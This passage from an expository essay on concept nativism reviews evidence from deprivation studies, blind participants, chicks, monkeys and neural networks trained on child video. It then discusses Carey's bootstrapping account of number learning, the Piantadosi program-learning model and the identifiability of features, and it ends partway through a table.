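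A concept found in every society could still have been learned. Suppose that people can learn it only from a certain kind of experience, which each society provides with probability *p*. The chance that 20 societies that have had no contact with one another all have the concept is then *p*²⁰. This is about one in a million if half of societies provide the experience, about 12% if 90% do, and 100% if all do. Universality is therefore strong evidence against learning from anything that varies a great deal between societies, but it is no evidence against learning from things found in all of them, such as gravity, hands, edges and other people.

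According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cultural universals may reflect shared environments and similar solutions that societies reached independently. Separately trained networks can also develop shared features without any innate concepts. Carruthers treats a concept's universality as evidence of innateness mainly when the concept also appears early in infancy and likely has an evolutionary benefit.

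It can also be hard to establish that a concept is universal. *Beyond Newton* (2024) argues that most research in cognitive science assumes that the mind works the same way everywhere, despite half a century of criticism from cross-cultural researchers. Literacy is a counterexample, so a psychologist who tests only people who can read may mistake an effect of schooling for a universal feature of the mind.

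The argument works best when the groups differ in the experience that an empiricist thinks is responsible for the concept. People blind from birth are a good test because they have never had the visual experience that others learn from.

### The argument from neural wiring

Brains are plastic, meaning that their organisation changes with experience, and many people think this counts against rationalism. When people who went blind early in life read Braille, their visual cortex becomes more active. Surgeons have rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to the orientation of what the ferrets saw, and the ferrets could find objects by sight. If any part of the cortex can do any job, there seems to be no need for innate specialised systems.

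Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, reply that these changes are more limited than they look. In the ferrets, the later sound-processing areas stayed largely as they were and did not turn into areas for shape or motion. The first stages of sight and hearing may also involve similar calculations. Laurence and Margolis also discuss EB, a boy who lost the left half of his brain to surgery at two and a half. By 14, his language was nearly normal. He used areas in the right hemisphere that mirrored the usual language areas on the left, as one would expect if the brain had a spare copy of the same plan.

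There is also evidence that much of the brain's layout doesn't depend on experience. Matthijs Verhage and his colleagues bred mice whose nerve cells couldn't release the chemicals that carry signals between them. The mice died at birth, but until then their brains looked much like those of their normal siblings, with the same layers and pathways. This is strong evidence about anatomy, but it doesn't show that any area already represents anything.

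Studies of blind people bear more directly on concepts. Laurent Renier and his colleagues played piano chords from different places to people who were blind from birth or had lost their sight by the age of two. When the participants judged where a chord came from, part of the visual cortex that usually represents location was more active than when they judged which chord it was. Bradford Mahon and his colleagues asked sighted people and people blind from birth to judge the sizes of named animals and artefacts. In both groups, judgments about animals activated the outer part of an area used in recognising objects, and judgments about artefacts activated the inner part. Visual experience can't explain this arrangement in the people blind from birth.

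Apurva Ratan Murty and his colleagues found something similar for faces in 2020. They asked people who had been blind from birth to explore 3D-printed faces and other objects by touch. The faces produced a stronger response than the other objects in the brain area that responds most to seeing faces in sighted people.

Brain damage is another source of evidence, because a fully flexible brain should work around it. Martha Farah and Carol Rabinowitz studied a boy called Adam, who suffered brain damage when he was one day old. At 16 he performed at chance on questions about living things but normally or nearly so on questions about artefacts. He also had difficulty with facts about living things that don't concern how they look, so he had not simply lost visual information. The rest of his brain had not taken over in 16 years. Farah and Rabinowitz concluded that the human genome specifies the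 distinction between living and non-living things.

This conclusion goes well beyond what Adam's single case can support. It is easier to believe that some brain tissue is especially suited to learning about animals than that a newborn already has the concept LIVING THING. Laurence and Margolis could accept this, since such tissue would still be a specialised system for learning.

Reading makes it harder to infer a specialised system from a fixed location in the brain. Laurence and Margolis note that reading activates the same small area in literate people everywhere, to within a few millimetres. But writing is far too recent for people to have evolved a system for it. They suggest that this area has an innate structure that happens to suit reading. If so, everyone might also represent animals in the same place only because that place suits the task, perhaps through its connections.

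Some parts of the visual cortex also take on very different work in blind people. Marina Bedny and her colleagues reported in 2011 that parts of it respond to sentences in people blind from birth, and a later study with Shipra Kanjlia found that parts respond to arithmetic. An area that processes grammar when it could have processed edges is much more flexible than one that locates chords instead of lights. The argument from neural wiring is therefore convincing for some areas, but not for the cortex as a whole.

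### What newly hatched chicks know

Researchers can directly control what animals experience. Chicks are especially useful because they can see and walk soon after hatching, and because they imprint, following the first conspicuous object they see as if it were their mother. An experimenter can therefore choose almost everything a chick sees and use its movements to infer what it recognises.

In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato hatched chicks in the dark and showed them moving dots, some of which followed the joints of a walking hen. The chicks preferred these to dots that moved randomly or as a rigid shape. They liked the dots of a walking cat just as much, so they seem to start with a preference for anything that moves like an animal, but no particular idea of a hen. Regolin and Vallortigara had already found that chicks imprinted on a partly hidden triangle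 later preferred a whole triangle to the visible fragments. Unlike the four-month-olds with the rod, these chicks had almost no time to learn that things continue behind other things.

Justin Wood raises chicks in chambers where the only objects are pictures on screens. In a 2013 study, each chick spent its first week with a single object that turned through a limited range of angles. In the second week it had to choose between this object and another, and it usually recognised the familiar object even from angles it had never seen.

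In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood tested whether recognizing an object from new angles, as chicks do, requires innate knowledge of objects. They simulated the chicks' chamber, recorded what a chick would see as it moved around, and used these images to train vision transformers, a standard type of image network with little built-in knowledge of objects. The networks learned to encode objects in a way that also worked for new angles. The comparison is unusually fair because the networks and the chicks had much the same visual experience. It shows that this experience contained enough information for a relatively general learner to learn this.

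A later experiment is harder for empiricists to explain. In 2024 Justin Wood, Spelke and several colleagues raised chicks in a virtual world where objects disappeared behind one screen and reappeared behind another without crossing the gap. The chicks saw thousands of these events and never saw a hidden object behave normally. But they still searched for an object where it had disappeared, just like chicks raised with normal objects. A learner that only followed the statistics of its experience should have come to expect objects to teleport. Chicks seem to expect objects to persist because of how they develop before hatching, not because of what they see afterwards.

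These experiments are mainly evidence about chicks, which have to follow their mother within hours of hatching. A human baby can't walk for about a year and has much more time to learn. But the experiments do show that evolution can produce abstract expectations about objects without visual experience, so rationalists aren't proposing anything biologically strange when they attribute such expectations to infants.

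### Monkeys that never saw a face

Two studies of how monkeys perceive faces seem to contradict each other. In a 2008 study, Yoichi Sugita took infant macaques from their mothers soon after birth and raised them for six months to two years without letting them see any faces. Their human carers kept their faces covered. When Sugita then showed the monkeys photographs, they preferred to look at faces, both human and monkey, and could tell individual faces of either species apart. He next let each monkey see either human or monkey faces for a month. Afterwards it could readily distinguish only faces of the species it had been seeing.

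Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues also raised monkeys with masked carers, and in 2017 reported brain scans as well as eye movements. Normal macaques have face patches, areas of the visual cortex that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. The three face-deprived monkeys had no face patches but did have patches for other categories, such as hands. They didn't prefer to look at faces either, whereas normally raised monkeys did, even before their face patches had developed.

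Arcaro and Sugita disagree about behaviour, so their results can't be reconciled by saying that one tested only brains and the other only behaviour. The two teams used different pictures and tests, and with so few animals it is hard to know how far to trust any difference between their results.

Arcaro and his colleagues think face patches can develop without an innate template. At birth, visual cortex is laid out as a map of the visual field. Monkeys usually look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly fall on the centre of the map, and this could turn the cells there into face detectors. Monkeys that look at hands will get hand detectors instead. Evolution has to supply only the map, a way of learning, and something that makes faces worth looking at.

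Rationalists can reply that the monkeys may have lost something they were born with. Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel showed in the 1960s that if a kitten can't use one eye, its visual cortex largely stops responding to that eye, even though the connections were there at birth. Arcaro and his colleagues acknowledge that experience may be necessary to maintain face patches rather than to create them. On this reading, Sugita's monkeys still had their innate interest in faces. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes deprivation studies one-sided, because they support innateness if a deprived animal has an ability but needn't count against it if the ability is missing.

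The blind participants in Ratan Murty's study had a face area without ever having seen a face, but they had lived among people all their lives and had faces of their own to touch. Their face area is therefore not decisive evidence for the rationalists. Both results would make sense if the area needs some experience of faces but not sight. Ratan Murty's result is still a problem for Arcaro's explanation, because someone who has never seen can't have trained the centre of her visual field by looking at faces. Ratan Murty and his colleagues suggest that the area's long-range connections to other parts of the brain determine where face selectivity develops.

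### Selectivity without training

If a network can develop face detectors without an innate template for faces, perhaps a brain can too. In 2021 Seungdae Baek, Se-Bum Paik and their colleagues went further by testing an untrained network. They used the architecture of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, but left its weights random. When they showed it pictures of faces and other objects, some units responded much more strongly to faces.

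Units can pass a test of selectivity by chance. The AlexNet layer just before the final stages has 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units. If the test wrongly passes one unit in a thousand, about 43 will pass even if none is truly selective. But the face units that Baek and his colleagues found also behaved like monkey face cells in several respects, and the researchers could train a simple classifier to detect faces from the units' responses. They also found units that preferred other kinds of objects, so random connections do not favour faces in particular.

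The same group reported a similar result for number that year. Gwangsu Kim and his colleagues showed an untrained network pictures of dots and found units that responded most to a particular number, even when the dots' size and spacing varied. They traced this to simpler units whose activity only rises or only falls as the number increases. Suppose one unit's activation rises with the number of dots until it reaches four and then stays level, while another stays level up to four dots and then falls:

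| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rising unit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Falling unit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

A unit that adds the two together will respond most to four dots. With enough random connections, a network will contain many units like this, which respond most to different numbers of dots.

These units are unlearned and therefore innate. But counting them as a victory for rationalists would be odd, because they depend on a general architecture and random numbers, and nothing in the network was designed for faces or counting. A selective unit is also not a concept. The untrained network can't use its face unit for anything, including thinking about faces, until someone trains the network or trains a classifier to interpret its responses. Baek's result is best seen as a suggestion about what learning might start from.

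Other experiments have varied the training. In 2021 Shan Xu and her colleagues trained AlexNet on a large set of photographs after removing those with faces. The network still developed some selectivity for faces, but less than a normally trained one, a result between those for Sugita's monkeys and Arcaro's. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and her colleagues trained a single network to recognise both faces and objects. It came to use largely separate units for the two tasks, although nothing in its design required this.

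So learning can produce a specialised system. Margolis and Laurence (2023) accept this in *Making sense of domain specificity* and say that even chess expertise is specialised for a domain. They would need further evidence to show that a specialised system in an adult brain is unlearned, or grew out of something unlearned and specialised.

### Learning from one child's video

The most direct way to test what experience can teach is to train a network on recordings of a child's experience. The SAYCam project recorded video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children for about two hours a week over roughly two years. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and their colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one of the children, about 1% of his waking hours between the ages of 6 and 25 months.

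Their network turns video frames and transcribed speech into vectors. Training moves the vectors of a frame and an utterance closer when the two occur together, and moves the vectors of other pairs apart. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the word and frames showing balls will end up with similar vectors. To test the network, the researchers gave it a word and four frames and checked which frame's vector was closest to the word's. It chose correctly about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy was about 35% with photographs of unfamiliar examples on plain backgrounds.

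In another 2024 study, Emin Orhan and Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of one child's video, without labels or speech. On visual tests, their best networks averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Training on video from the other two children gave similar results.

In 2025, Vong and Lake used automatic transcription to extend the first of these studies to more than 500 hours of video from all three children. Networks of several designs learned to link words to objects from each child's recordings, although what they learned differed from child to child. Also in 2025, Xueyi Ke and colleagues examined individual units inside the original network and found some that detected objects whose names had not appeared in its training data. If they are right, the network had formed visual categories before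 it had words for them, as infants seem to do.

Quentin Garrido and his colleagues at Meta challenged core knowledge more directly that year. They tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, much as psychologists test babies. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, such as one where an object vanishes behind a screen, and measured which it predicted worse. On one set of these tests, it picked out the impossible video 98% of the time. A version trained on only about a week of video still did better than chance. The researchers concluded that an understanding of how objects behave doesn't have to be built in.

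V-JEPA's design mattered, however. It predicts a learned, abstract description of the hidden part rather than individual pixels. Networks that predicted pixels did little better than chance on the same tests. In harder tests later in 2025, with more complicated scenes, most models, including V-JEPA's successor, were close to chance, while people made very few mistakes.

Each of these successes shows that a particular kind of network can learn a particular concept, or something close to it, from particular data. That refutes the claim that the data are too poor for any general learner, but it doesn't show that children learn the same way. The networks also have biases of their own. Many image networks are built to detect the same patterns in every part of a picture, and the researchers chose the training method, often after others had failed.

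The child also shaped what the videos recorded. He decided where to point his head, he picked up the things that interested him, and his parents talked about whatever he was looking at. If he had an innate interest in faces or hands, the recordings would already reflect it. Vong's network also received separate written words, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. Other differences made the network's task harder, because it was trained on only a small fraction of what the child saw and couldn't move or touch anything.

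The chicks in the teleporting world show how a network could succeed on normal videos and still be a poor model of an animal. We would expect a network like V-JEPA to learn that objects teleport if it never saw them do anything else, but the chicks saw objects teleport thousands of times and did not learn this. We would find out more about how animals learn from an experiment that gave a network and an animal the same strange world than from another high score on normal videos.

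### A simple cue for hands and gaze

A learner could start with something between a general ability to learn and an innate concept. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman built a program to learn about hands, which are hard to find by statistics alone because they are small and constantly change shape. Without giving the program a description of a hand, they gave it a detector for what they called mover events, in which a moving part of the image touches something stationary and makes it move or change.

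In ordinary life, the thing that moves other things is very often a hand, so the detector picked out many pictures of hands from the videos. The program used these to learn what hands look like. It could then recognise hands that weren't moving, and learned to find them from their position relative to the rest of the body. This worked better than the other cues the researchers tried.

The program next learned to tell where people are looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so the line from the face to the hand at the moment of contact gives the direction of gaze. By collecting many such moments, the program learned to work out this direction from the appearance of the head, even when the person wasn't reaching for anything.

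The detector is unlearned and more specialised than a general statistical learner, but it contains nothing about hands or eyes. Spelke's object system also includes the principle that objects affect one another on contact, and the detector needs only a small part of it. A rationalist can count the detector as one more structure in the acquisition base, and an empiricist can count it as a simple sensitivity to motion. Either way, a baby need not start with the concept HAND, though without some cue of this kind she might never pick hands out from everything else she sees.

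## How do children come to understand exact numbers?

Number is a good test of whether learners can go beyond their starting primitives, because psychologists know a fair amount about how infants represent quantities, and the concept SEVEN clearly applies to collections of seven things and no others. If infants can't express SEVEN and older children can, the older children must have either built the concept from parts they already had or added a new primitive. Susan Carey argues that they added a new primitive, and number is her main example against the building blocks model.

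### What infants start with

Newborns, rats and pigeons can all tell roughly how many things there are. Carey and Barner (2019), in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, compare the mental symbols involved to lines, with a short line for two and a longer one for ten. These symbols are noisy, and the noise grows with the number. Suppose that someone's impression of *n* things has a standard deviation of 0.15 × *n*. When she compares *a* things with *b* things, the difference between her two impressions has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(*a*² + *b*²). If the noise follows a bell curve, we can work out how often she will pick the larger collection:

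| Collections | Standard deviation of the difference | Correct choices |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 and 2 | 0.34 | 99.9% |
| 10 and 20 | 3.35 | 99.9% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.54 | 97% |
| 7 and 8 | 1.59 | 73% |
| 10 and 11 | 2.23 | 67% |

The approximate number system distinguishes quantities only by their ratio, so ten and twenty are as easy to tell apart as one and two. But it can't express SEVEN, because it has no symbol that applies to seven things and not to eight. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, adds that it has no symbol for exactly one, so it can't express "one more" either.

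Infants also have a system that tracks individual objects by creating one symbol for each, so an infant who sees three crackers stores something like {cracker, cracker, cracker}. In 2002 Lisa Feigenson, Carey and Marc Hauser let infants of 10 and 12 months watch crackers go into two buckets and then crawl to one of the buckets. The infants usually chose the bucket with more crackers when the buckets held one and two, or two and three. With two and four they chose at random, even though the ratio is the same as for one and two. They were apparently relying on the tracking system, which in infants can hold only about three objects.

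The tracking system is exact, but it has no symbol for three. It represents three crackers with one symbol for each cracker, so the number is only implicit in how many symbols there are. It also can't hold seven objects at once, so it can't represent SEVEN even implicitly.

Carey thinks young children also get some help from grammar. The word "a" means something close to "one", and some languages have grammatical forms for two or three things. But no known language has one for exactly five, or for any larger number.

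Carey's argument depends on this list being complete. Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel argue that children have an innate way of counting without words, including a successor function, which takes any whole number to the next one. If they are right, children have the concept SEVEN from the start and only have to learn which word goes with it. Carey replies that nobody has found such a system in people who never learned to count. Her examples are speakers of Pirahã, which has no counting words, and deaf people who invented their own signs because they had no access to a sign language. This is evidence against an innate stock of exact numbers, but not against every innate ability that counting might draw on. Pirahã speakers can match one row of objects exactly with another when both are in view.

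### The Give-N task

Children can recite number words long before they know what the words mean. In the Give-N task, an experimenter puts out about ten toy fish and asks the child for different numbers of them. A child counts as a two-knower if she usually gives two fish when asked for "two" and doesn't also give two when asked for other numbers. Carey and Barner and Carey describe the following stages for middle-class American children:

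| Stage | Typical age | What the child does |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting | Soon after 2 | Says the words up to about "ten" but doesn't know what they mean |
| One-knower | Between 2 and 2½ | Gives one fish for "one" and a handful for any other number |
| Two-knower | 7 to 9 months later | Gives the right number for "one" and "two" |
| Three-knower, sometimes four-knower | By about 3½ | Gives the right number up to three or four |
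| Cardinal principle | 3½ to 4 | Counts out any number she can recite |

The cardinal principle is the rule that the last word you reach in counting a collection gives the number of things in it. Children learn "two" and then "three" one at a time, but later they suddenly succeed with all the words they can count to, rather than learning "five" and then "six" separately.

The stages also show up in other tasks. A three-knower asked to estimate the size of a collection without counting does well up to three but answers randomly for larger ones.

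Children don't seem to learn "ten" by linking it to the approximate magnitude of ten things. Carey and Barner describe an experiment with 60 children who had recently learned the cardinal principle. The experimenters taught them to pick the picture with "ten" animals over a picture with some other number, such as 20. The children learned which of these pictures to choose, but when they saw new animals in new arrangements, they were right only 52% of the time with 10 and 20 animals and 50% of the time with 10 and 30, although children of this age can easily see which picture has more.

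### Carey's bootstrapping

Carey calls her explanation Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) and her 2014 article, she describes these steps:

1. **The child memorises a list.** At first "one, two, three, four" means no more to her than "a, b, c, d". The words are placeholders, and all she knows about them is their order and how to point to one thing for each word.
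2. **She learns the first few meanings separately.** She stores a model of a single thing, {*i*}, and applies "one" to any collection that she can match with it one to one. She uses {*j*, *k*} for "two" in the same way, and similar models for "three" and perhaps "four".
3. **She notices a coincidence.** When she counts three cups, she finishes on "three", which is also the word she already uses for a collection of that size.
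4. **She draws an analogy.** Moving to the next word in the list corresponds to adding one more thing to the collection.
5. **She generalises.** She concludes that this holds for the whole list, so "five" applies to collections with one more thing than "four", and so on.

The child can now use "seven" for exactly seven things. Carey considers SEVEN a new primitive because the child didn't define it using concepts she already had. It gets its meaning partly from its place in the list of number words and from the way the child uses that list to count.

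Learning to count is harder than learning ZEBRA from a template, because the template already provides a role for any new animal concept, while a child learning to count has to construct both the role and the concept. This may explain why a child can learn a word for a new animal in a moment but needs more than a year to learn how counting works.

The second step is controversial. David Barner argues that children don't build whole numbers from perceptual systems at all, and that small and large numbers are separate learning problems. On his view, children learn "one", "two" and "three" much as they learn singular and plural. A 2013 study supports part of this. Children who spoke Slovenian or Saudi Arabic, which both have a special form for two things, learned "two" earlier than English-speaking children. Carey also gives grammar a role, so this result doesn't count against her general account,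 but it suggests that tracking objects is only part of the explanation.

### A child who counts in circles

In *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) argue that this induction can't give anyone the concept of the natural numbers. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can both count to nine and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both work out that each word in the count means one more thing than the word before. Fran then learns to count in the usual way, but a parent teaches Jan that the word after "nine" is "none", followed by "one" again. Jan calls ten cookies "none" and calls both eleven and twenty-one cookies "one".

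Jan, like Fran, follows the rule that the twins discovered, moving to the next number word whenever someone adds a cookie. But her system has only ten numbers, arranged in a circle, while the natural numbers never run out or repeat. The rule leads to the natural numbers only if "next" already follows their structure, so an explanation based on the rule seems to presuppose the structure it should explain.

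Rips and colleagues say this is worse than the usual problem that any evidence fits many generalisations. When the twins discover the rule, neither knows how the list continues, so neither is choosing between ordinary and circular numbers.

This is a strong objection to the claim that the induction alone yields the concept of natural number, but a weaker one to the claim that it yields SEVEN. A child whose list ends at "ten" can use the rule to work out what "seven" means without any idea of what comes after "ten". Carey now makes only the more limited claim. She says the child concludes that if you add one thing to a collection and count again, you will reach the next word in the list. She calls this "not yet the successor function", and thinks children need several more episodes of learning to acquire a general concept of whole numbers.

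### Was the hypothesis already there?

The other main objection follows from Fodor's general argument that learners can't test a hypothesis they have no way to express. In *Innate and Learned*, Georges Rey (2014) argues that an analogy can't give a mind new expressive power, because the learner has to understand the analogy first. To see that three things differ from two in the way that two differ from one, a child would already need the idea of adding one. Rey also asks why the child settles on the right generalisation rather than, for example, taking "five" to be the name of one particular collection.

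Carey agrees that an analogy needs two structures to compare, but points out that the child spends more than a year building them. Memorising the list of number words is like memorising a phone number, and doesn't involve testing a hypothesis. The child must be able to tell that taking two things from three leaves one, but infants can already do this with small collections, whereas the successor function applies to every number. Carey thinks grammar rules out many of the wrong generalisations, because by this age children can tell that number words don't behave like names.

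Her best example of a learner making this kind of leap is Alex, an African grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg trained for over thirty years. Alex learned to use "three" and "four" for collections of objects, then "two" and "five", then "one" and "six". He later learned to call the written numerals 7 and 8 "sih-none" and "eight", and learned that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 is smaller than 8. Nobody had told him how many things these words stood for, but the first time someone showed him seven objects and asked how many there were, he said "sih-none". He also got 11 of 12 questions right when asked to find the group of seven or eight blocks among groups of six to ten.

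Carey points out that Alex had no examples of seven objects labelled "seven" against which to check a guess about the word's meaning. He also had no memorised counting list. What he had learned was consistent with 7 meaning any number above six, but he assumed it meant the next number. This is good evidence that an animal can extend number words without being taught each meaning. It is weaker evidence for a new primitive, since Alex might have linked the words to approximate magnitudes. He was also only one bird, and his training was exceptional.

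Mathematicians can define the whole numbers using logic and a few further principles. Carey concedes to Rey that if young children turned out to have enough innate logic to do the same, she would stop claiming that bootstrapping increases their expressive power. She would still claim that bootstrapping is how they actually learn. The disagreement therefore depends partly on what logic toddlers have, and Carey admits that psychologists know little about this.

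In a commentary published with Carey's *Précis*, Lance Rips and Susan Hespos raise a related puzzle. If a child computes her new concepts from her old ones, why couldn't we use the same computation to translate the new concepts into the old? One answer is that a process can produce a symbol without defining it. An indigo bunting's brain uses the rotation of the night sky to compute which stars mark north, but the resulting symbol isn't a combination of symbols the bird already had. Carey's account requires the count list to work similarly, with the words and the child's use of them contributing something that earlier concepts didn't contain.

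Even if Carey is right about number, her explanation may not extend to other concepts. Margolis and Laurence think "bootstrapping" covers several different processes. A child learning to count starts with words she doesn't understand and relies heavily on their order to learn what they mean. Carey also applies the term to the reasoning of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who began with the idea that something in the sun moves the planets. He understood this idea, and its structure didn't guide him to the analogy he eventually used. Thought experiments differ from both cases and need not involve matching one structure to another.

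### Learning to count as learning a program

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, turned the problem into one that a computer can solve. Their learner receives collections of objects paired with number words, and looks for a short program that gives the right word for each collection. It builds its programs from 15 primitive operations:

- **Small collections:** test whether a collection has exactly one, two or three members.
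- **Sets:** pick out one member, remove some members, join two collections, or find what they have in common.
- **Logic:** AND, OR, NOT and IF.
- **Words:** find the next or previous word in the count list, and check whether two words are the same.
- **Recursion:** run the whole program again inside itself.

Two of the possible programs are, in plain English:

```
TWO-KNOWER
If the collection has one member, answer "one".
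Otherwise, if it has two members, answer "two".
Otherwise, give no answer.

COUNTING
If the collection has one member, answer "one".
Otherwise, remove one member, run this program on
the rest, and answer with the word after the result.
```

Given three ducks, the counting program removes one and runs again on the other two. It removes another and runs on the last duck, which gives "one". It then moves one word forward in the count list for each duck it removed, first to "two" and then to "three". The same few lines work for any collection, as long as the list has enough words.

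The learner weighs two things. Shorter programs are more probable before it sees any examples, and recursive programs also pay a penalty. Each program then gains or loses probability according to how well it predicts the words people use. If the list has *N* words and *α* measures how reliable speakers are, the word someone actually used has the following probability:

| The program's answer | Probability of the word | With *N* = 10 and *α* = 0.75 |
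|---|---|---:|
| The same word | *α* + (1 − *α*)/*N* | 0.775 |
| No answer | 1/*N* | 0.1 |
| A different word | (1 − *α*)/*N* | 0.025 |

Giving no answer is four times better than giving a wrong one, so the learner doesn't guess at the meanings of larger numbers. It first becomes a one-knower, understanding only "one", because people say "one" to children far more often than any other number word. More examples justify a longer program that also covers "two", and then one that covers "three".

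The learner switches to counting when the counting program's better predictions outweigh the penalty on recursion. In the main simulation, this penalty multiplies a recursive program's probability by *e*⁻²⁵, or about one in 72 billion. Each time someone correctly uses a word above "three", the counting program gives that word 0.775/0.1 = 7.75 times the probability that the three-knower program does. Thirteen such examples overcome the penalty, since 7.75¹³ is about 360 billion, if we ignore the difference in length between the programs. The learner then gets all the larger numbers at once, as children do.

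The stages come in the same order across a wide range of penalties for recursion, but their timing depends on the penalty. With no extra penalty, the learner starts counting soon after it learns "one", while a very large penalty keeps it a four-knower for a long time. The model therefore explains why there might be a sudden change, but it doesn't predict the age or stage at which the change happens.

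It also offers an answer to the problem of Fran and Jan. Piantadosi and colleagues gave the learner examples from a circular system in which six things were "one" again, and it learned that system. Circular programs were still possible with ordinary examples, but the learner didn't settle on them because they were longer and made worse predictions. Piantadosi and colleagues didn't explain how a child learns that the list of number words itself never circles back, which was Rips and colleagues' main question.

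### Does the program save the building blocks model?

On this account, children don't need a new primitive to understand "seven". All 15 operations are available from the start, and the learner only has to find the right combination. Piantadosi and colleagues say that novelty comes from combining existing operations. Fodor would call this belief fixation, but a defender of the building blocks model can agree and still say that the program explains how a child gets from a few simple operations to exact numbers.

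However, the model supports only part of the building blocks view. It shows how a learner could compose number concepts from primitives, but Piantadosi and colleagues say that the primitives need not be innate, as long as children have them by the time they start learning number words. At least one ingredient, the count list, clearly comes from other people.

Carey accepts that children could in principle learn this way, but denies that the program performs bootstrapping. The learner starts with explicit symbols for one, two and three things, whereas she thinks a child has to create them. Knowing what "one" means also doesn't help the learner with the other words, and it could find the counting program without ever having been a two-knower. On Carey's account, children need the first few meanings to make the analogy. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013), in *Can statistical learning bootstrap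 the integers?*, also doubt that the program does what Carey describes.

Carey's most serious objection is to the choice of primitives. The simulation examined about 11,000 programs, even though the researchers had limited it to 15 useful operations. A child has many other concepts and doesn't know which ones matter, so she faces what Spelke calls the curse of a compositional mind. Piantadosi and colleagues don't claim that children search the way their computer does, but they would still need to explain how a child finds the right program in a much larger space.

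The two accounts also make different predictions. In the program-learning model, a learner that hears only "one", "two" and "three" will never switch to the counting program, because the three-knower program explains everything it hears. A child who relies on analogy might still come to understand counting, since she already knows the rest of the list. It would be unethical to keep children from hearing larger numbers, but some families use them more than others. In 2011 Elizabeth Gunderson and Susan Levine found that children knew more about number words later if their parents had often counted or labelled groups of four to ten visible objects. Talk about smaller groups was less predictive. This fits the program-learning model, although parents who count more may differ in other ways, and more counting might also help a child notice the analogy.

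### Knowing that there is always a next number

Carey originally thought that children learn the cardinal principle by working out that each number word means one more than the last. In 2008 she and Barbara Sarnecka tested this by putting five toys in a box, telling the child there were five, and adding another. They asked whether there were now six or seven. Children who passed the Give-N task did better than chance, while children at earlier stages guessed.

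Later studies found that many children who pass the Give-N task don't understand this. Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and Barner tested 84 of them in 2012. Many didn't know that neighbouring number words differ by exactly one, or even which of two words in their count list stood for more things. They did better with small numbers such as five than with larger ones such as 25, even if they could count past 30. If they had worked out a general rule for the whole list, they should have been able to apply it to both.

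In 2017 Pierina Cheung, Miriam Rubenson and Barner tested 100 children between the ages of four and seven. They asked the children what happens when you add one to various numbers, and whether there is a biggest number or whether you can always add another. Children typically didn't understand that every number has a successor until they were about five and a half or six, roughly two years after they learned to count out collections correctly.

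Before then, a child's idea of number can resemble Jan's. Piantadosi and colleagues quote an interview with a child who thought that numbers stopped at "million and ninety-nine" and then started again from zero. When the interviewer suggested a million one hundred, the child replied, "I wish there was a million and one hundred", but insisted there wasn't.

Carey and Barner now suggest that children who have just passed the Give-N task may be following a blind procedure. They know to count and stop at the right word, but don't yet understand why this gives the right number. This is a significant change to Carey's account, because an insight that children have at six can't explain what they learned to do at four. The suggestion is less of a problem for the program-learning model, because a child could run the counting program correctly without being able to think about how it works.

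Children may eventually learn that numbers never end from the number words themselves. An English-speaking child who can count to a hundred has heard the pattern "twenty-one, twenty-two" repeat with "thirty", "forty" and so on, and can use it to continue from numbers she has never practised. In 2020 Rose Schneider, Barner and their colleagues compared children learning Cantonese, Slovenian, English, Hindi and Gujarati. Children learning Hindi and Gujarati, which have much less regular number words, tended to do worse on questions about successors. In almost every language, the children who could use the pattern to keep counting were also better at these questions. This doesn't prove that children learn about successors from the pattern, but if they do, that would explain why they can count out seven fish long before they know that numbers never end.

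## When do the data determine a single set of features?

Two learners can agree about everything they observe and still describe it with different features, just as a learner with only NAND can form the same concepts as one with AND, OR and NOT. When the features are directions in a space, mathematicians can often prove whether the data allow more than one set of features.

A model is identifiable if different settings of its hidden quantities always predict different data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the example of a computer that simulates a coin by drawing a number from a bell curve and reporting heads if the number is above zero. If the curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, heads comes up about 69% of the time. A mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 6 give the same result, because the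 chance of heads depends only on the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. Nobody could work out which curve the computer uses from the flips alone, however many they saw.

### Turning the axes

Suppose that each stimulus is a point in the plane, and that a learner describes it by its coordinates along two features at right angles. One learner uses the horizontal and vertical axes. Another uses the same axes turned by 45 degrees, which point along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The point (1, 0) has coordinates 1 and 0 for the first learner, and 0.71 and −0.71 for the second. The second learner can still reproduce the point exactly:

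0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) − 0.71 × (−0.71, 0.71) = (1, 0)

This works for every point and every angle, so if the learners only have to reproduce the data, no data can favour one pair of axes over another.

Now add a cost for using many features, equal to the sum of the coordinates with their minus signs removed. The point (1, 0) costs 1 on the original axes and 0.71 + 0.71 ≈ 1.41 on the turned ones. In general, a point at distance 1 along an original axis costs |cos θ| + |sin θ| when the learner's axes are turned by an angle θ. The table compares data that lie on the two original axes with data spread evenly round a circle, all at distance 1 from the centre:

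| Turn of the learner's axes | Average cost, data on two axes | Average cost, data round a circle |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| 10° | 1.16 | 1.27 |
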